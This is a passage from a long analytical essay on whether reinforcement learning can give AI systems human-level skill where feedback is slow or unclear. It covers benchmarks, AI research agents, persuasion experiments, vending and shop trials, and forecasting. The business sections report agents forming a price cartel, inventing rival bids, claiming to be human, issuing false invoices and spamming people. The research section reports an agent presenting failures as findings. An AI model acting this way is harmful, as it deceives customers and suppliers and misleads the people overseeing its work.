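The result also weakens a claim in *ARC-AGI-3*. The paper held that models can automate a field only if the base model knows it well and answers can be checked exactly, whereas human reasoning does not depend on knowledge of the field. Astra learned games whose designers had tried to make specialised knowledge useless, but success could still be checked exactly because a level ends as soon as the player wins. ARC Prize adds that the games are fully predictable and have fixed goals, and it does not claim that Astra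 has general intelligence.

Training on similar games could have contributed to Astra's score. The foundation believes this happened with its two earlier tests, because Google's Gemini 3 used their standard colour code without being told it. The foundation gave ARC-AGI-3's private games rules that overlap little with those of the public games, which reduces the effect of such training but can't rule it out. If Astra practised on thousands of invented games, its score would be evidence that such practice transfers to new games of the same general kind. The companies' bet requires transfer to much less similar work, such as running a business.

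### What people bring to a new task

The human advantage in these experiments could come from several sources, some of which help because feedback is scarce. One is inherited structure. In the 1960s, the psychologists John Garcia and Robert Koelling found that rats that fell ill after drinking learned to avoid the drink's taste, but not the lights and sounds that had accompanied it. Rats that received an electric shock instead learned to avoid the lights and sounds. The rats were apparently born with a bias about what causes what. An animal with such a bias can learn from a single bad meal, even if the illness comes hours later, because it has few possible causes to consider.

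Knowledge from earlier experience also narrows the possibilities. For example, a player who sees a ladder tries climbing it. Players were slow in Dubey and colleagues' redrawn games, which shows how much people depend on such guesses. A causal model, meaning an idea of how the parts of a situation affect one another, also lets a person predict the result of an action without trying it. One failure can then rule out many other plans that rely on the same mistaken assumption.

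Imitation and instruction let people learn from others' trial and error. For example, people can learn that death cap mushrooms are poisonous without eating one. Professions with slow feedback rely heavily on this kind of learning. A trainee lawyer reads about thousands of past cases and watches experienced colleagues long before winning or losing a case alone. Language models learn similarly from the text they are trained to predict, but much of what a trainee learns in an office is never written down.

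Curiosity makes people try things to find out what happens, even before they get any reward. Machines can do this too. StochasticGoose, which won a preview contest for ARC-AGI-3 in 2025, used RL to predict which actions would change the picture, so it could learn before it won a level. It scored 12.58% on three hidden games. However, it still looked for a winning combination by exploring as many actions as it could, whereas a curious person might test a specific guess about the rules.

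Finally, people can learn something lasting from a single event. Of all the human advantages, this one has the least satisfactory machine counterpart so far. A cook who once grabs a hot pan with bare hands will remember it for years. A language model can react to an event that is still in its context, but it normally keeps nothing once the session ends.

### Whether evolution and childhood count as training

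Defenders of current methods reply that people don't really learn from so little. Evolution shaped the brain over hundreds of millions of years, and an adult has had decades of experience. They argue that it is therefore fairer to compare an adult with a model that has already learned from a vast amount of text than with an untrained network.

This is a good objection to the early Atari comparisons, but evolution and text training provide different things. The human genome has about 3 billion letters, each one of four, so it can hold at most 6 billion bits, or 750 megabytes. Ord estimates that GPT-4 could store about 5,000 times as much. Evolution therefore can't have passed on nearly as much detailed knowledge as a language model contains. It could have passed on a good way of learning, along with drives and biases like those of Garcia's rats. If so, more text may not make up for what evolution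 supplied, but better learning algorithms might.

Evolution is also a form of trial and error, with sparse, slow feedback. Each life gives little more than one result, the number of surviving offspring, and only after years. Evolution still produced human intelligence, but it took an enormous number of lives. This supports the optimists' view that trial and error can reach human abilities in principle, but also the sceptics' doubt that a company could afford enough trials.

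Children hear much less language than language models are trained on. A child who heard 20,000 words a day would have heard about 130 million by the age of 18, while GPT-4 learned from around 10 trillion tokens, over 70,000 times as many. *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* puts the overall difference in learning from examples at a factor of a million. Children also get a great deal of information from seeing, touching and acting, which the word count doesn't include. But children born blind also learn to speak and reason, so visual data probably can't explain the whole difference.

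Even if prior training explains why adults learn quickly, a model will learn as quickly in a given field only if its own prior training covers the right things. ARC-AGI-3 makes the comparison the defenders ask for by giving an adult and a trained model the same new game, and the best model now does very well. But the games give feedback after every move, so they can't show how quickly a trained model would learn where feedback is slow.

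### Learning on the job

An employee keeps learning at work, while a language model's network usually stays fixed after release. Patel argues in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* that this has to change, because the most valuable information, such as how a particular organisation works and which mistakes the model makes there, appears only once people use the model. By his estimate, AI companies use 30% to 50% of their computing to serve users, and almost none of it improves the model. He compares such a model to a gifted student who gets ever more classroom exercises but is never allowed to take an internship.

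Jerry Tworek, a former OpenAI researcher who worked on its reasoning models, similarly says in The Decoder's *Former OpenAI researcher says current AI models can't learn from mistakes* that "there isn't a very good mechanism for a model to update its beliefs" after it fails. He would not call a system generally intelligent unless it could work its way out of difficulties. But he doesn't say the network itself must change, so a model that revised its ideas within a session might partly satisfy him.

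The opposing view is that learning in context is enough if a model can use a long enough context. ARC-AGI-3 supports this view more than anything else discussed here. Astra worked out unfamiliar rules and applied them on later levels, and better memory alone made it far more successful. But these games are very short tasks, since people typically spend only about eight minutes on one they solve.

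A job that takes six months to learn involves far more material. Someone who listened to speech at 150 words a minute for eight hours a day would hear about 9 million words in 125 working days. That is around 12 million tokens, nearly 70 times the 175,000-token limit OpenAI used in its July experiment, not counting anything the employee sees. Some models accept much longer contexts, and summaries can shorten the material, but a summary may leave out a detail that turns out to matter months later.

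Patel also objects that a model must store data for every token in its context, so the amount stored grows as it learns. People instead compress what they learn, which he thinks helps them apply it elsewhere. Another disadvantage for a company with millions of users is that what the model learns in context in one office stays there, whereas a change to the network would benefit everyone.

When Astra could run code, it kept notes and built small software libraries for the games it was playing. A company could save such files and give them to the model in its next session, much as people use manuals. This would preserve facts and procedures without retraining, but it would be less useful for skills that are hard to put into words, such as sensing that a negotiation is about to fail.

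Changing the network can erase a model's older skills, and the model might reveal one customer's documents to another. The biggest problem is that experience at work doesn't come with reliable scores. A user who stops asking questions may be satisfied or may have given up, and by Ord's bit count, even a clear verdict on one long job would teach the model very little.

Pooling corrections from many users would help with common work such as tax returns, but not with rare decisions such as those a founder makes. For those, a model would still have to learn a great deal from each case, whether it updates its network or relies on its context.

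## Where current AI systems have improved quickly and where slowly

If hard-to-get feedback limits trial-and-error training, AI systems should have improved fastest at work that a program can check in seconds. They should have improved more slowly at work that is easy to check but hard to repeat, and most slowly where only experts or later events can judge the result. Progress since 2024 mostly fits this prediction, though persuasion is an exception. But researchers have measured much of the harder work only once, and a single low score can't show whether progress is slow.

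### Mathematics and software

FrontierMath Tier 4 is Epoch AI's set of research-level mathematics problems with answers that a program can check. When it launched in July 2025, the best score was about 5%. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% and then solved the last problem that no AI had solved, as the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*

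The later score comes from a corrected set of 43 problems rather than the original 50, because Epoch AI had found errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. The correction explains little of the rise. Even if 42% of the original Tier 4 problems had been impossible to get right, the best early model would have solved only about 9% of the rest.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, describes similar progress in software. On SWE-bench, where a model has to fix a real bug and pass the project's own tests, scores rose from low single digits to near the maximum in two years. The top scores are hard to interpret because leading models had been trained on some of the problems, according to an OpenAI audit reported by The Decoder.

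Other measures show rapid progress. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, rates software tasks by how long they take a skilled person and estimates the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. Anthropic reports that this length grew from about four minutes for its best model in March 2024 to 12 hours two years later. Anthropic also asks each new model to speed up a program that trains a small AI model. The average speedup rose from 3-fold in May 2025 to 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to reach 4-fold. The speedups depend on how slow the original program was, but every model started from the same one.

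### Computer use

When AI agents operate ordinary software through a screen, a program can often check the result, but, as Patel argues, developers can't let thousands of agents practise on live websites. *OSWorld 2.0* (XLANG Lab and collaborators, 2026) introduced a test of 108 such jobs, which take a person a median of about 1.6 hours. In one, the agent has to file an expense claim, which involves reading the company's rules, matching receipts with emails and bank records, and revising the claim when a new email arrives.

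A program, with some help from a model judge, checks the final state of the computer against a set of checkpoints, 27 per task on average. The table shows the best results when the benchmark was released in June 2026.

| Model | Tasks fully completed | Score with partial credit | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 20.6% | 54.8% | $72 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 18.2% | 48.9% | $34 |
| GPT-5.5 | 13.0% | 49.5% | $26 |

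Claude Opus 4.8 scored 20.6% on the benchmark, down from 83.5% on its predecessor, where a typical task takes a person about two minutes. Strict marking explains only part of the drop. An agent that passed each of 27 checkpoints 94% of the time, independently of the others, would fully complete about 19% of tasks and have a partial score of 94%. The actual partial score was 54.8%, so the agent often missed large parts of the job.

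According to XLANG Lab, the agents forgot instructions, overlooked messages that arrived during the task, and guessed when they should have asked the user. They rarely failed because they couldn't click the right button or write code. They spent less than 7% of their effort recovering from mistakes and repairing them. Practice on long tasks might well correct such habits, but it would be expensive, even though checking the results costs little. At the listed cost, one group of 16 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 would cost about $1,160, although a company probably pays less to run its own model.

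As Patel suggests, developers can build copies of websites for AI systems to practise on. XLANG Lab built copies of 31 web services, including email and banking. Trained annotators produced about 90% of the tasks, while tasks proposed by a language model often had unrealistic files or were easy to cheat on. Fixing the shortage of practice environments therefore seems to require mainly labour and money, which AI companies can supply more easily than time.

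OpenAI later reported a score of 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0. It used partial credit, so the nearest earlier figure is 54.8%, not 20.6%. *RSIAgent* (2026), which describes another agent tested on the benchmark, defines the two measures as follows:

partial score = 100 × sum of task scores / number of tasks

full completion = 100 × number of tasks with a score of exactly 1 / number of tasks

A partial score of 72.6% could come from an agent that scored 0.726 on every task and completed none, or from one that completed 72.6% of tasks and got nothing for the rest. A higher partial score also doesn't always mean more completed tasks. GPT-5.5 had a slightly higher partial score than Claude Opus 4.7 but completed fewer tasks.

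Even the comparison with 54.8% is uncertain, because developers run the benchmark in different ways. *RSIAgent* uses an August release and reports results on only the 82 tasks that work offline. *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026) describes an agent that attempted all 108 tasks from the June release but could type commands directly into the operating system, whereas most of the original agents mainly used the screen. OpenAI's score is 18 points higher than the best earlier one, which probably reflects some real progress, but it doesn't measure how many whole jobs the system can finish.

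### AI research

AI research includes both checkable and open-ended work, so progress on the two can be compared within one field. On CORE-Bench, a model receives the code and data behind a published paper and must reproduce the results. According to Anthropic, the success rate rose from about 20% in 2024 to near the maximum fifteen months later.

Anthropic also gave a group of Claude agents a research problem with a fixed score. The score measured how well a weak model could supervise the training of a stronger one, from 0% if the stronger model did no better than the weak one to 100% if it did as well as when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers reached about 23% in a week. The agents reached 97% after a combined 800 hours, using methods they devised themselves. However, people had chosen the problem and the score, and the result didn't carry over cleanly to full-sized models.

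Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested an AI agent on research tasks that had no fixed score. They gave Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but were not yet public. One question was whether a developer can adjust a language model's personality traits separately by changing its network. The other was how to detect when new data has made a certain kind of prediction model unreliable. For each question, the agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on running the model, and extra money for experiments. The researchers who wrote the papers then reviewed its work as they would a conference submission.

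The agent did all the engineering, including repairing faulty GPU set-ups and running hundreds of experiments. This surprised the researchers' colleagues, nearly all of whom had expected it to get stuck on technical errors. But the researchers rejected both of its papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agent had started with sensible ideas, similar to the researchers' own first ones, but dropped them after small tests on artificial or hand-picked data and wrote up the failures as findings. In one run it planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five hours.

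The agent also got plenty of feedback from a copy of the model, which reviewed its drafts about fifteen times and never recommended acceptance. Many of the reviewer's criticisms matched the authors', but the agent mostly responded by adding caveats instead of redesigning the experiments. Kirgis and colleagues suggest that a reliable AI reviewer could supply rewards for reinforcement learning. They can't tell whether this one was reliable, because both papers were poor and a reviewer that rejected everything would have done just as well.

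These failures partly fit the sceptical argument. A researcher may learn only after weeks whether abandoning an idea was a mistake, so it is hard to train a model to make that decision well. But both papers also exceeded the conference's nine-page limit, and both runs left more than half of the $3,000 unspent. A program can check page counts and spending, so slow feedback can't be the whole explanation. Kirgis and colleagues think the agent lost track of its instructions as it condensed its notes, which is a problem with long tasks in general.

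Two papers are also very little evidence. The reviewers knew that an AI system had written the papers, and they had spent months answering the same questions in their own way. Nobody gave a human researcher the same six days, so we don't know how many people would have passed. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that some of them were already known to doubt that AI will soon improve itself rapidly. When they repeated one project with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own software, most of the same problems appeared, though the agent used up its budget in just over two days. They couldn't test Anthropic's strongest model because the company had limited its abilities in AI research.

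AI-written papers have done better in ordinary peer review. In 2025, a major language-processing conference accepted a paper by Zochi, a system from Intology, after people had helped prepare the manuscript. Kirgis and colleagues reply that a developer can submit many papers and report only the successes. They also cite an experiment in which two NeurIPS committees reviewed the same submissions. The results implied that a second committee would reject about half of the papers the first had accepted. Their objection is fair, but such inconsistency also makes a rejection by one set of reviewers weaker evidence than it may seem.

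### Persuasion

AI systems already persuade people better than experts do in text conversations, although no program can check whether an argument has changed somebody's mind. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 participants. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, chatted with a person or an AI system that argued for it, and then rated their agreement again.

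The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. They chose the topics, prepared for about eight hours each and could win up to £1,000. They raised agreement by 8.3 points compared with a chat about an unrelated topic, while the AI systems raised it by about 12.9. In the fourth experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Professional fundraisers increased the average donation by 6.6 pence, and Claude Opus 4.6 increased it by 21.3 pence.

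These findings count against the broad sceptical claim that machines will fall short of people wherever a program can't check the result. They are weaker evidence against the claim about trial-and-error training, for two reasons. First, the experiments gave fairly quick feedback. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes and ended with a numerical measurement, and a developer could pay participants for thousands of such conversations at once. Second, the AI systems' advantage seems to have come mainly from speed and general knowledge, which they can acquire without trial and error.

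The AI systems wrote 294 words per message in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When Hackenburg and colleagues made the AI write at human length and speed, it did only as well as debaters who had received extra coaching. Across the groups of people and AI systems, the average number of checkable factual claims per conversation accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness. The number of accurate claims accounted for 75%, so participants apparently responded more to the volume of information than to its truth.

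The coaching results show how hard it is for people to improve this skill. The debaters could see how far each of their earlier conversations had shifted opinion and what the AI would have written instead. After eight hours of coaching, they were only 1.0 point more persuasive, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Most of the AI systems' effect also disappeared with time. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, it had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, while the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4. About four and a half months after the fundraising experiment, neither the AI nor the fundraisers had a detectable effect on new donations. A political campaign needs opinions to last until election day, and the AI's advantage over people at the five-to-ten-month follow-up was only 1.5 points. A campaign also has to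 decide whom to approach and what to promise, which these experiments didn't test.

### One curve or several

Anthropic considers it unlikely that progress will soon stall. *When AI builds itself* acknowledges that good research judgement might not come from more computing and data, but argues that every ability the company can measure, including code quality and success on open-ended tasks, "has so far followed the same curve". Ord reads this as treating all the skills as one rising curve, whereas he thinks performance follows a lower curve on tasks that are harder to verify.

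Wiblin's *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026), a summary of a podcast interview, reports Ord's argument that recent leaps are concentrated in tasks with verifiable rewards. In his example, an AI system would have to run 100,000 unprofitable cafés before it learned to run one at a profit. This exaggerates the difficulty, because a base model's training data already includes a great deal about running cafés, and daily sales provide some feedback long before the annual accounts do. But nobody could reset the café and try the same year again, whereas an AI system can attempt the same mathematics problem many times.

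Anthropic's main evidence is Claude's success rate on the most open-ended programming tasks that its staff set, which reached 76% in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. Another copy of Claude judged whether each session had succeeded, and the mix of tasks may have changed over those months. More importantly, these tasks are open-ended in a different sense from Ord's. In Anthropic's example, an upgrade was crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, and Claude traced the fault to one obscure setting. Claude had to work out where to look, but it was easy to check whether the crashes had stopped. Progress could be rapid on such tasks and still be slow on tasks where success is hard to recognise.

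A second test comes closer to measuring judgement. Anthropic collected 129 moments when a researcher had made a poor decision, and asked models what they would have done next. A copy of Claude that knew how each session had ended then compared the model's suggestion with the researcher's decision. It preferred the suggestion in 51% of cases for the best model of November 2025 and in 64% for the best model of April 2026, which suggests that judgement is improving too. But at 127 other moments, when the researcher had made a good decision, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time.

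Percentage scores from different tests can't be compared directly, but task length provides a rough common scale. Claude Opus 4.6 completes about half of the software tasks that take a person 12 hours. On OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, the slightly newer Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 fully completed only 20% to 24% of tasks that take less than 45 minutes, and none that take more than 163 minutes. Leading models also complete about 80% of two-minute tasks, so the length at which they succeed half the time is probably between 2 and 45 minutes, at least 16 times shorter than in software.

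This supports Ord's view that there is more than one curve, but it doesn't show that verifiability separates them, because a program can check most computer tasks too. The two tests are also marked with different strictness. The lower curve may still rise as fast as the higher one, in which case AI systems would reach the same level at other kinds of work a few years later. The sceptical conclusion holds only if the lower curve flattens, and there are too few repeated measurements to tell whether it will.

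### Other explanations for uneven progress

Differences in training data could produce much of the same pattern. The web contains a vast number of programs and worked mathematics problems, but few recordings of people using an expense system. Published papers describe what worked and usually leave out abandoned ideas, which were the information Claude needed in Kirgis and colleagues' experiment. Training data also explains the persuasion results better than the ease of getting feedback does, because the web is full of arguments and facts about public policy.

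Commercial priorities explain this uneven progress less well. AI companies have good reason to concentrate on software because they sell a lot of programming tools, but research-level mathematics has a much smaller market and improved just as dramatically. Leading companies also openly aim to automate AI research, yet Claude still did much better at the parts of that work that can be checked. Money probably affects how quickly a company builds practice environments for a field more than whether training in them works.

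Visual input may hold back computer use, since models learn mostly from text, but it doesn't seem to be the main obstacle. In *OSWorld 2.0*, GPT-5.5 scored 51.2% with partial credit on tasks that required visual precision, slightly above its overall average of 49.5%, while Claude Opus 4.7 scored 43.9%, below its average. Both models were weakest where they had to work out or keep track of information that the instructions didn't provide. Models have also improved quickly on ARC-AGI-3, even though its games consist entirely of coloured squares.

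Researchers prefer tests that a program can mark, so most evidence on the speed of progress concerns checkable work. Developers can also model training tasks on these benchmarks. XLANG Lab released the tasks, websites and recordings of agents' attempts from OSWorld 2.0, so any company can now build similar ones for training. If scores on it keep rising quickly, this may show that developers can train whatever they can measure without showing that the skill extends to unfamiliar offices. Kirgis and colleagues' test avoids this problem, but it needs experts and days of reviewing for every paper, so it will produce few results.

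We can't isolate the effect of RL from the record of AI progress. Between the first and last FrontierMath scores, companies changed their models' text training, size, RL and software tools, and they rarely publish how much each change contributed. Better memory nearly tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score on ARC-AGI-3's public games without further training. Companies also do more RL in fields where it already works, so rapid progress in mathematics could reflect an advantage of easily obtained feedback or just the amount of effort spent there. Controlled experiments such as Yin and colleagues' avoid this problem, but only for small models.

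## Science, business and forecasting, where results come late

In science, business and politics, people may wait years to find out whether a decision was right. In May 2026, Dwarkesh Patel used the history of science to argue that developers can't easily train AI systems to make great conceptual breakthroughs. His reason was that no test available at the time of past breakthroughs would have reliably picked out the better theory.

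### When the data favour the worse theory

If the Earth circles the Sun, nearby stars should shift slightly against distant ones over the year, an effect called stellar parallax. Aristarchus proposed a Sun-centred system in the third century BC and Copernicus published his in 1543, but nobody measured parallax until Friedrich Bessel did in 1838. He found a shift of about 0.3 seconds of arc, about 200 times smaller than the best observers could detect before the telescope. If Aristarchus and Copernicus had been rewarded for matching observations, they would have been penalised for predicting a shift that nobody could see, unless the reward also took into account their explanation that the stars were extremely far away.

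Copernicus couldn't make up for this by predicting the planets better, because he assumed circular motion and the real orbits are ellipses. Patel says the Copernican model was less accurate than Ptolemy's Earth-centred one. But the historian Owen Gingerich (1975), in *"Crisis" versus Aesthetic in the Copernican Revolution*, compared old almanacs with modern calculations and found errors of about the same size before and after Copernicus. He also rejected the popular story, which Patel repeats, that astronomers had spent centuries adding circles to Ptolemy's model to correct it.

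Patel's argument works even if the Earth-centred and Sun-centred theories were equally accurate. Suppose an algorithm scores four theories by their average error, which is 2.0 degrees for two Earth-centred theories and 2.1 for two Sun-centred ones. The group-relative update gives the Earth-centred theories a weight of +1 and the Sun-centred ones −1, the same weights it would give if the gap were 20 degrees, because it divides by the standard deviation. Training would push the system away from the Sun-centred theory, which Kepler later made far more accurate by replacing its circles with ellipses.

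A reward for simplicity might not have helped, since Copernicus added small circles to remove a device he disliked from Ptolemy's model. One good argument for his system was that it explained why planets sometimes appear to move backwards across the sky. In his system this happens automatically when one planet overtakes another, while Ptolemy had to build it in. But nobody in 1543 could have known how much weight a reward should give this argument.

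But the wait was shorter than the date of 1838 suggests. In 1610, Galileo saw that Venus goes through a full set of phases, which ruled out Ptolemy's system but not Tycho Brahe's, in which the Sun circles the Earth and the other planets circle the Sun. In 1729, James Bradley reported a yearly shift in the direction of starlight caused by the Earth's motion. By then, most astronomers had already accepted that the Earth moves, without the decisive measurement.

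Rewarding a method of reasoning instead of a theory is also difficult, because a method that succeeds in one case can fail in a similar one. When Uranus strayed from its predicted path, Urbain Le Verrier inferred that an unseen planet was pulling on it, and in 1846 astronomers found Neptune almost exactly where he said it would be. Mercury's orbit also departed from prediction, by 43 seconds of arc per century, and the same reasoning led astronomers to propose a planet called Vulcan. An algorithm rewarded for predicting Neptune would have given Vulcan a higher probability. But Vulcan doesn't exist, and Einstein explained the discrepancy in 1915 with a new theory of gravity.

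Better data can even count against a good idea for a time. In 1815, William Prout proposed that the atomic weights of all elements are whole numbers, but chlorine was measured at 35.5, and more careful measurement only moved it to 35.46. About a century later, scientists realised that chlorine is a mixture of atoms, roughly three quarters with a weight of 35 and a quarter with a weight of 37, which gives an average of 35.5.

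Patel argues convincingly that developers can't calculate a reliable reward for such choices when a theory is new. This is a weaker reason to think machines can't make them, because scientists had no such reward either. Scientists relied on judgement that Patel thinks nobody can fully put into words, but a language model has read many of their arguments and may have picked up some of that judgement. Patel also thinks science needs stubborn people who keep unpopular programmes alive. A company could assign copies of a model to rival theories, though it would have to prevent training from making them all favour the same one.

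### Scientific work with a quick check

Much scientific work doesn't involve choosing between theories, and some of it can be checked quickly. A program can check a formal proof in seconds, a simulation can test a design in hours, and a laboratory assay can show in days whether a molecule binds to a protein. Developers can use all three kinds of result as rewards. Automated machine-learning research has advanced furthest on tasks with this kind of score.

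The same difficulty arises when a quick check is used in place of a slow result. In two large trials of the same design, the drug aducanumab removed amyloid plaques, a sign of Alzheimer's disease, from patients' brains, but it slowed mental decline in only one. A reward for removing plaque would have scored both trials as successes, and a system trained on it could have become very good at designing such drugs without learning whether plaque is the right target. AI systems may therefore speed up work within a research programme long before anyone can train them to decide which programme to pursue.

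### A simulated year of running a vending machine

Andon Labs, a start-up, tests whether AI agents can run a business. In the original *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), an agent operates a simulated vending machine. Each task is simple, but performance often got worse over a long run. According to the leaderboard site Steel.dev, all the models had some runs in which they misread delivery schedules, forgot orders or went off on tangents from which they rarely recovered. These failures weren't clearly related to how full the context window was, so lack of memory was probably not the main cause.

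Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* covers a simulated year. The agent starts with $500, and its score is its final bank balance. Suppliers may overcharge or go out of business, deliveries may arrive late, and customers may demand refunds. One run takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages and 60 to 100 million tokens, according to the Japanese site TechFeed. The table gives averages over five runs. The two oldest results come from Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits*.

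| Model | Final balance |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | $10,937 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $9,619 |
| Grok 4.6 | $9,047 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | just over $8,000 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | just under $5,500 |

The best balance nearly doubled in the seven months between Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-6 Astra, but it is still only about a quarter of the $63,000 that Andon Labs estimates a strong human strategy could earn. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* gives this figure, which does not come from a person playing through the year.

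The benchmark simulates the year, so it tests whether an agent can stay organised over a long job, not whether a system can learn from results that take a year to arrive. The final balance doesn't show which decisions made the money. *AutoVend* (2026), which introduces a similar test with several sites, notes that newer benchmarks also measure progress along the way or trace gains and losses to particular actions.

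The agents' mistakes have changed as the models have improved. GPT-5.1 trusted suppliers too much. It once paid a firm that had gone out of business, and it bought cans of soda for $2.40 each. Claude Opus 4.6, competing against other agents at the same location, organised a cartel that raised the price of bottled water to $3. Claude Opus 5 invented rival bids to bargain with suppliers, broke agreements with competitors and ignored complaints that should have led to refunds, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*.

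Such behaviour might lead to lawsuits or drive customers away from a real shop, but a simulated shop loses money from it only if the developer has programmed a penalty. A system trained to maximise the final balance could therefore learn that cheating suppliers is profitable, and the mistake would show up only when it dealt with real suppliers.

### AI agents with real customers

Real customers have been harder for AI agents than simulated ones. In Project Vend, Anthropic and Andon Labs gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet a small shop to run in Anthropic's office. Its tools included web search, notes, control over prices and a chat channel with customers (Simon Willison, *Project Vend*). The agent lost money at first, let employees talk it into steep discounts and claimed to be a human in a blue blazer (Observer, *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store*, 2026). A second phase went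 better, but Anthropic had changed the model, instructions, tools and agents' roles all at once, so nobody can tell which change helped (IntuitionLabs, *Andon Labs' Project Vend*, 2026).

In a similar trial at the *Wall Street Journal*, an agent with $1,000 bought a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish, and went broke. The journalists had set out to manipulate it, and ordinary customers rarely try so hard. Still, a shop that anyone can talk into giving away its stock won't last long. To prepare an agent for manipulative customers, a simulator would have to include them.

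Andon Labs has since opened larger businesses. It gave an agent called Luna $100,000, two human employees and a San Francisco shop with a three-year lease at $7,500 a month. Rent alone would use up the money in just over 13 months. In September, the headline of Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) described a shop with no customers that was losing money fast. Another agent, Mona, runs a café in Stockholm, where PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026) reported early success. With only one shop and one café, Andon Labs can't tell whether the difference comes from the city, the product, curious visitors or the agents' decisions.

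The worst results come from Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026). The company gave each of seven agents a computer, $300 and 72 hours to make as much money as possible. None earned anything. One sent strangers $12,431 in invoices for work it hadn't done, another collected about 780 job seekers' email addresses and spammed them, and a third chose to sleep for more than 40 hours. Few people could start a profitable business from nothing in three days, and the company had no human comparison group, so the false invoices are clearer evidence of poor judgement than the lack of revenue.

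### How good people are when feedback is poor

Patel asks what training environment could make an AI system as good at politics as Lyndon Johnson or at building a rocket company as Elon Musk. These are extreme examples, and people also struggle to learn from late, unclear results.

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein came from rival traditions, one of which studied errors of judgement and the other the skill of experts such as fire commanders. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they agreed that people develop reliable intuition only if their environment is regular enough for what they notice to be a good guide to what will happen, and if they get enough practice with good feedback. Experienced nurses can sense that a premature baby has an infection before the test results come back, but people who pick shares or make long-range political forecasts can feel just as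 confident without being accurate.

For *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), Philip Tetlock collected forecasts from 284 political experts over about two decades and compared the forecasts with what happened. On average, the experts did little better than chance, and simple statistical rules, such as extending the recent trend, were more accurate.

Success in business is also partly luck, and fame makes founders seem more skilled than they are. Suppose 10,000 founders each start five companies, and every company has a 10% chance of success whoever runs it. About 86 will succeed at least three times, and they will probably look exceptionally skilled. Real founders do seem to differ in skill. *Performance Persistence in Entrepreneurship* (Gompers, Kovner and colleagues, 2008) found that founders backed by venture capital had about a 30% chance of success if their previous company had succeeded,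 compared with 18% for first-time founders. But those who had failed before had only a 20% chance, so one failure apparently taught them little.

The sceptical conclusion is harder to defend if human skill is modest where feedback is poor, because a machine then wouldn't need to learn much from such feedback to match most people. It might still fall well short of the best, who may have learned from others or noticed regularities that most people miss.

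### Forecasting tournaments

Forecasting allows a direct comparison, because tournaments score people and machines on the same questions before anyone knows the answers. Metaculus, a forecasting platform, compared a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of leading bots in early 2026. Typical questions asked how many cars Tesla would deliver in a quarter or whether OpenAI would file to sell shares by a certain date. For a yes-or-no question, the bots' score against the professionals is

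score = 100 × ln(bots' probability for what happened / professionals' probability for it)

If the bots give an event a 70% probability and the professionals give it 80%, the bots score −13 if it happens and +41 if it doesn't. The bots averaged −1.25 over 99 questions of several types (95% confidence interval −4.87 to 2.37), up from −20 in the previous comparison, in 2025. On yes-or-no questions, an average of −20 would mean that the bots typically gave the actual outcome a probability about 18% lower than the professionals did, and −1.25 would mean about 1% lower.

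The professionals did better on 64% of the questions, but when the bots won, it was often by a larger margin, so the best bots had almost caught up as a team. Nine of the ten professionals still had a higher total score than any single bot.

On 5 September 2026, an AI system won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, and other AI systems came second and fifth, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. Jeffrey Liang built the winning bot in less than 150 hours and spent a couple of thousand dollars on computing and data. The Cup's entrants aren't necessarily the world's best forecasters. Its scoring rewards those who stay close to the right answer for longest, which may favour bots because they can update every forecast whenever there is news.

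The comparison with the best human forecasters is less direct. In July, the Forecasting Research Institute reported in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier tournaments. One system ranked above them on questions from prediction markets, which often concern one-off events. But the institute last collected the superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so it had to estimate how they would have done on later questions.

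These results are strong evidence that machines can roughly match skilled people at forecasting questions that resolve within a few months, but they don't show that trial and error produced the skill. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, suggests that AI judgement is generally worse than human judgement and that speed makes up for it. An agent can do a week's research in half an hour, and Preseen's agent read election results in Amharic for one question. Speed also seems to explain much of the AI systems' advantage in persuasion.

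### Training on questions that already have answers

In forecasting, developers can also avoid the delay by testing a model on questions that have already been settled. They give the model only information from before the outcome and score its forecast immediately. Start-ups use this method to find out which instructions and data would have improved past forecasts, and they can run the same question as often as they like.

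The same scores can serve as a reward for RL. A common one, the Brier penalty, is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Suppose an event has a 70% chance of happening. A model that says 70% has an expected penalty of

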